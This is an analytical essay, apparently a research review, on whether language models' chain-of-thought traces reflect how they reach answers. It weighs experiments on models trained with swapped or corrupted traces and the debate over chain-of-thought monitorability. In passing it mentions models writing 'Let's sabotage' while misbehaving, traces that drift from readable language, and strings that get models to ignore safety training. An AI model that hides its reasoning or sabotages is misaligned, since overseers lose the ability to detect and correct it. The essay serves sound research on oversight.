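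Leaving the correct trace aside for the moment, accuracy on problems of familiar length could follow one of four main patterns:

| Another irrelevant trace | Filler | Nothing | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The model answers from the question, and the trace is idle |
| Same | Same | Lower | The model needs extra tokens to compute with, but any tokens will do |
| Same | Lower | Lower | The model needs tokens of the kind it trained on, but not these particular ones |
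| Lower | Lower | Lower | The model's own trace carries information about the problem that a reader can't see |

The last pattern would be the most surprising, since nothing in random swapping would train the model to put such information in its traces. The experimenter should also check whether the model is copying its answer from the borrowed trace. In grade-school math, that trace ends in a number, so the experimenter can count how often the model's new answer equals it. If they match more often than expected by chance, the model is copying from the trace, and the lower accuracy isn't evidence of hidden information.

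The correct trace is most informative on problems that the model gets wrong, because an unchanged answer on a problem it already solves would mean very little. The swapped model in the grade-school experiment solves only 36.6% of problems with ten operations, so its accuracy has plenty of room to rise. A sharp rise after a correct trace would show that the model can still use a trace when the content is relevant, while no change would show that training on irrelevant traces had taught it to disregard their content.

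The main difficulty is that the model has never answered after filler or without a trace. Including a few examples of each in training would fix this, but the model might then learn a separate method for those cases. It would therefore be worth testing models trained with and without the examples.

Wang and colleagues used a mask that hides the question from the answer tokens. Another version of the test could hide the trace instead, while leaving its text in place, so that the answer would have to come from the question alone. This would avoid giving the model unfamiliar text, but the model would still be running with a mask it had never trained with.

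The first pattern is most likely in grade-school math, where the swapped model was no more accurate than the answer-only model. The result for the small maze models is much harder to predict. If their large lead over answer-only training came from computation done while generating the irrelevant log, accuracy should collapse when the log is removed. If the lead came from training on the logs, removing the log should make little difference once the model has adapted to answering without one.

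## Whether a right answer after a wrong trace demonstrates unfaithful reasoning

In every experiment that trained models on corrupted traces paired with right answers, the models solved many problems after writing invalid traces. The results were mixed on whether writing those traces helped. The table shows how many percentage points each model trained on corrupted traces scored above or below a model trained on answers alone.

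| Test | Training traces | Valid traces written | Difference from answer-only | Did anyone test dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, small model | Swapped | 0% | +73.3 | No |
| Wilson mazes, Qwen3-8B | Swapped | 0% | −1.7 | No |
| Drunkard mazes, Qwen3-8B | Swapped | 0% | −23.4 | No |
| CoTempQA, Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong steps | At most 20% | +3.6 | Chi-squared only |
| CoTempQA, Llama-3.2-1B | Wrong steps | At most 19% | +0.9 | Chi-squared only |
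| CoTempQA, Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong steps | At most 22% | −3.6 | No |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong steps | At most 7% | +16.9 | Chi-squared only |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | Wrong steps | At most 20% | −4.5 | Chi-squared only |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong steps | 0% | −2.7 | Chi-squared only |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | Wrong steps | 0% | −10.3 | Chi-squared only |
| Grade-school math, 1 to 15 operations | Swapped | 0% | −5.9 | No |
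| Grade-school math, 15 operations | Swapped | 0% | −4.8 | No |
| Grade-school math, 15 operations | 10% shuffled | 0% | +73.8 | No |
| Grade-school math, 15 operations | 100% shuffled | 0% | −19.9 | No |

For question answering, the validity figure is the lower of the two step scores, which makes it an upper limit. The chi-squared test checks whether valid traces and right answers are associated across problems, not whether a model's answer depends on its trace.

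The row for Llama-3.1-8B comes from a follow-up run by Bhambri and colleagues, in which this larger model scored 82.9% on CoTempQA with answer-only training, 82.0% with correct traces and 79.3% with wrong ones. It didn't show the small lead that wrong traces gave the two smaller models on this dataset.

### What the change of sign means

If a model's traces don't affect its answers, it should do about as well as a model trained only on answers, or slightly worse, because it also has to learn to write the traces. The results for Qwen3-8B on Wilson mazes and for swapped solutions in grade-school math fit this prediction. They don't prove that the traces have no effect, because the answer-only model shows only that the network can learn to answer directly. Another copy of the network, trained on traces, might reach a similar score by a different method.

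A large positive difference rules out the simplest version of the claim, that the traces have no effect at any stage. The small maze model gained 73 points from logs of other mazes, so those logs must have had some effect. That effect may have occurred during training, in which case the log that the model writes at test time could still have no influence on its answer. This lack of influence is the simplest explanation when the difference is close to zero, but at +73 points it is only one of two serious candidates.

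Trace validity doesn't predict whether a model gains or loses, since it is 0% for both the swapped and shuffled grade-school models. The 10% shuffled model gains 74 points, almost the same as the small maze model, but the two gains need different explanations. Scrambling 10% of the sentences in a grade-school solution affects 21% of its tokens and leaves the rest readable and relevant, whereas a log of another maze contains nothing about the maze being solved.

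### The argument in full

Written out, the argument from these results to unfaithful reasoning has seven steps:

1. The trace does not derive the answer.
2. If the model had reached its answer by following the trace, the trace would derive the answer.
3. So the model did not reach its answer by following the trace.
4. If the model did not follow the trace, writing it played no part in producing the answer.
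5. So the trace is not how the model got the answer.
6. Models that never trained on corrupted traces get their answers in the same way.
7. So their traces are not how they get their answers either.

The argument is strongest for swapped traces. The grade-school solution about canned peas and canned broth would explain an answer of 0, but the model's correct answers after it were 11 and 7. The trace is therefore a false explanation of either answer, which is clear without editing it. The first three steps of the argument hold in such a case because a calculation about broth cannot lead to the number of bones in a shark.

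One clear case of a right answer after a wrong trace refutes the rule that a fluent, well-formed trace before a right answer must be how the model got there. Readers of traces may rely on that rule without stating it. The errors in the traces are expected, because the researchers put them into the training data. The new finding is how many problems a model can still solve after such training.

### Invalid traces that the model may partly use

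The first two steps are much weaker when the trace is about the right problem. A stray capital letter, or a mistake that a later multiplication by zero removes, is enough to make a trace invalid, but the model may still have followed the trace's steps to the answer.

Valmeekam and colleagues write that if intermediate tokens had meaning for the problem, right answers should always come from valid traces and valid traces should always lead to right answers. This standard is demanding, because meaningful steps can be fallible. If an accountant's working contains two errors that cancel out, the accountant still used that working to reach the right answer.

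The counts from Puduppully and colleagues allow a better test than the 100% standard. If the correct-trace model ignored its trace whenever the trace went wrong and answered from the question alone, its accuracy after invalid traces should be close to that of the answer-only model. It is much higher, at 31.6% against 18.0% for problems with 20 operations and 31.8% against 17.7% for problems with 23. The problems that lead to invalid traces are probably harder than average, which makes the gap stronger evidence. Unless the correct-trace model is better at answering directly, which it was never trained to do, part of its success after invalid traces must come from the sound steps in them.

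On harder mazes, a smaller share of correct plans had valid traces. However, the joint shares of plan correctness and trace validity, calculated from the published accuracy and validity figures, suggest that the model does not switch to another method when the search gets long.

| Length of the true A* log, in tokens | Correct plans, % | Solved after a valid trace, per 100 mazes | Solved after an invalid trace, per 100 mazes |
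|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8 | 59.6 | 8.2 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 8.4 | 7.8 |

After invalid traces, the model solves about as many of the longest mazes as of the familiar ones. The share of correct answers that follow invalid traces changes mainly because successes after valid traces collapse. Successes after invalid traces rise modestly in the middle row, so the model may sometimes use a second method, but the rise is far too small to suggest a complete switch.

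Ordinary reasoning models also seem to rely partly on their traces. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 paper from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal causal effect on answers to math questions. This is often a reason to distrust a given step, but not to conclude that the whole trace has no effect on the answer.

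### False words and useful tokens

The fourth step infers what generating the tokens does from what the text means, and this inference fails even for swapped traces. A swapped trace describes the wrong maze, but generating it may still let the network do extra computation that it uses to find the answer. In that case, writing the trace is part of how the model got the answer, although no reader could learn the model's method from the text.

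Kambhampati and colleagues would probably agree, because their own account of traces contradicts the fourth step. They treat a trace as a learned "prompt augmentation". Write T for the task and PA for this added text, which is useful if

P(the answer to T + PA solves T) > P(the answer to T alone solves T)

A reasoning model would then be one that has learned to produce a suitable PA for each task. Nothing in the inequality requires PA to make sense to a person. As support, they cite work on unreadable strings that get models to ignore their safety training when someone adds them to a prompt. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman found in 2024 that strings of dots could do the work of a readable trace, according to Quanta Magazine. (The chat model that Lanham and colleagues tested gained nothing from dots, so this doesn't hold for every model.)

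They therefore argue that traces need not mean anything to the reader. They accept that some traces do, but argue that this may be a coincidence, left over from the human reasoning in the training data. Their criticism doesn't extend to research into how the tokens help the model itself. The swapped traces support their position well, since the small maze model did much better with logs that had nothing to do with its problem than with no logs.

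Kambhampati and colleagues write that no theory causally connects the meaning of the tokens to the answer, beyond the fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) offers at least part of such a theory. It argues that because transformers have limited depth, any reasoning model must pass a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps through its trace, which acts as working memory. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made a related case in July 2025, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarizes as showing that on hard enough tasks the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation.

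This answers the fourth step for hard problems, but it only partly answers Kambhampati and colleagues, because it shows that the trace must carry information, not that a person can read it. Korbak and colleagues accept this and rely on a second claim for readability. They argue that models first trained on huge amounts of human text tend to keep using words roughly as people do. That is an empirical claim about current models, and later training could undo this tendency.

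The small maze and grade-school models can't test that second claim, because they started from random weights and never learned ordinary language, but they do bear on the first. Without relevant content in their traces, the swapped grade-school models couldn't complete calculations longer than those in training. The shuffled models seem to extract values from traces whose order people would find very hard to follow, so a trace can be necessary to the answer and still be partly unreadable.

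A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solves 99.7% of the Wilson mazes without any trace, so these mazes evidently don't require one, even though they look hard. The swapped maze models' success after irrelevant logs is therefore a weak counterexample. The model also writes a maze plan move by move, and each move becomes input for the next, so the plan itself provides some of the working memory that Korbak and colleagues describe, unlike a grade-school answer, which is a single number. No case in the table shows a model writing a trace about something else and then solving a problem that demonstrably needs a trace.

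Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that he finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because describing the reasoning is much harder than guessing the solution. This would be a good objection if a trace were a report on reasoning that happens elsewhere in the network. But a trace can also be the reasoning itself, with nothing separate to describe. On 15-operation problems, the answer-only model did far worse than the model that wrote correct steps, so guessing the solution was clearly the harder task.

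He also compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words barely matter, though related ones may help. That comparison fits Qwen3-8B on familiar mazes, and perhaps the small maze model too. It fits long arithmetic badly, because training on lightly scrambled solutions to the right problems works far better there than training on intact solutions to other problems.

### From models taught to write bad traces to models that were not

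The sixth step extends the result to models that never trained on corrupted traces. But in swapped training, the contents of a trace don't help a model produce the answer, while ordinary training examples make it easy to copy the answer from the last step of the trace. If a model's answers are decoupled from its traces after swapped training, that training is largely the cause.

The grade-school experiment shows that a conclusion drawn from the swapped model can be wrong for the correct-trace model, even though both have the same architecture and the same problems. At 20 operations, the swapped model does no better than the answer-only model, so its trace most likely does not contribute to its answers. The correct-trace model scores about 65 points higher than either, almost certainly because of the steps it writes.

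Some of the same researchers give reasons to expect a milder version of the problem in commercial systems. Puduppully and colleagues note that Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, was rewarded largely for right answers. Valmeekam and colleagues compare their partly swapped training sets to the noisy traces that developers collect from the web or from a model's own successful attempts. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts whether reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces.

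These are good reasons to test commercial models, but they can't replace the tests. A model's own flawed solution usually addresses the right problem and contains many correct steps, so a training set that is half unrelated search logs is a poor model of it. Puduppully and colleagues write that extrapolating from their small synthetic models to frontier systems is unwarranted. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed also accepted that negative findings, particularly on small open models, may not carry over to the newest ones. The newest models' correct proofs and high benchmark scores don't settle the matter either, because they don't show how the models reached their answers.

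### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about monitoring, where a person or program reads traces for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this might work. Models need to write out their reasoning on some tasks, and tend to do so on others even when they don't need to. Only the first reason gives any assurance, and only for behaviour that takes a lot of reasoning. They also note that the usual tests of faithfulness don't distinguish between the two and mostly use simple question answering. This criticism applies to the experiments of Bhambri and colleagues, since their models could mostly answer without a trace.

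Korbak and colleagues say the connection between traces and answers needs protection. Kambhampati and colleagues object that, if so, the monitoring it allows may be an illusion, but a connection can be real now and still easy to lose. Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning on outcomes could make traces drift away from readable language, that training on the traces themselves could make them reflect the reasoning process less accurately, and that models with new architectures could reason at length without writing anything. Kambhampati and colleagues make the same prediction about reinforcement learning, so the two groups disagree more about how much meaning traces have now than about where training might lead.

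A trace can also be useful to a monitor without being valid. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's sabotage" in their traces while misbehaving, and a warning like that can be useful even if every calculation around it is wrong. An innocent-looking trace is much weaker evidence of safety than such a warning is of misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is not strong evidence when the task doesn't require a trace. Swapped traces are an extreme example, since their text contains no information about how the model chose its answer.

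Kambhampati and colleagues would have users or separate programs verify the solution instead of reading the trace. For a maze or a formal proof this is clearly better, because a checker can confirm the answer whatever the trace contains. It helps less when no checker exists, or when the worry is about an intention that the output doesn't reveal. They also argue from one of their group's studies, in which people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers. That is a good reason not to present traces to users as explanations, even if the answers do depend on the traces.

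On one practical point the two sides nearly agree. Korbak and colleagues warn that pressure to make traces look safe could make them useless for monitoring. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against making traces look more human, and say that when DeepSeek retrained R1-Zero to write tidier English, its accuracy fell without any measured gain in validity. (Korbak and colleagues leave room for training on traces if it improves a model's behaviour enough.)

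Puduppully and colleagues claim less than either side. They say that the validity of a trace and the correctness of its answer can diverge, and that they diverge more on problems longer than those in training. They don't dispute that monitoring imperfect traces can be useful, and they write that an invalid trace doesn't show that no useful reasoning occurred inside the model. The data support this reading best. However, they overreach slightly in treating validity as a prerequisite for any stronger claim about what a trace means, because an invalid trace can faithfully record a mistaken calculation.

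### How independent the evidence is

The maze, question-answering and grade-school papers share an author, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who also leads the position paper. Vardhan Palod is also an author of the maze and grade-school papers, so the three experiments aren't independent confirmations. The research teams share an interest in showing that valid traces and correct answers don't always go together, and to some extent they share a way of measuring this. However, the grade-school paper has a first author at another university. Shared authorship also evidently didn't force the results to agree, because the grade-school paper's swapped models did worse than models trained only on answers, which is the opposite of the maze result.

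Other groups have done related work but haven't repeated the central experiment. Li and colleagues came closest, in a run that used steps from other problems. Accuracy was lower than with the steps deleted, which is consistent with the grade-school result. Chandra and colleagues trained on solutions whose final answers were wrong, so their models had no right answers to pair with bad steps.

Twist and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, studied a different kind of separation by fine-tuning four open reasoning models on ordinary questions and answers without traces. The models still gave plausible answers, but their traces often became empty, incomplete or absent. In several settings, accuracy stayed high among responses that still had a proper trace, even as such responses became much rarer. The study isn't a replication, because it uses "valid" to describe the structure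 of a trace and not the truth of its steps. It does independently confirm that a large change in the traces can go unnoticed when only answers are scored.

Peer review offers some assurance, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments. Valmeekam and colleagues published the maze study in a journal that uses open review, and Bhambri and colleagues published theirs at a major conference. In Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses a group of sceptical papers from the summer of 2025, but the specific fault he names concerns a study by Apple researchers. He attributes its results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, an explanation that doesn't apply to models trained from scratch on swapped traces.

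In the maze experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a new model on irrelevant traces. The same article describes this as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones without harming its performance, which readers can easily mistake for editing a finished model's traces to test whether its answers depend on them. Kambhampati and colleagues also invite this confusion by calling the experiment a causal intervention. The term is accurate, but the intervention is on the training data, so it shows what a model can learn without relevant traces, not what a trained model does with the trace it has written. Puduppully and colleagues have released their code and trained models, which should make it fairly easy for another group to edit the traces directly.
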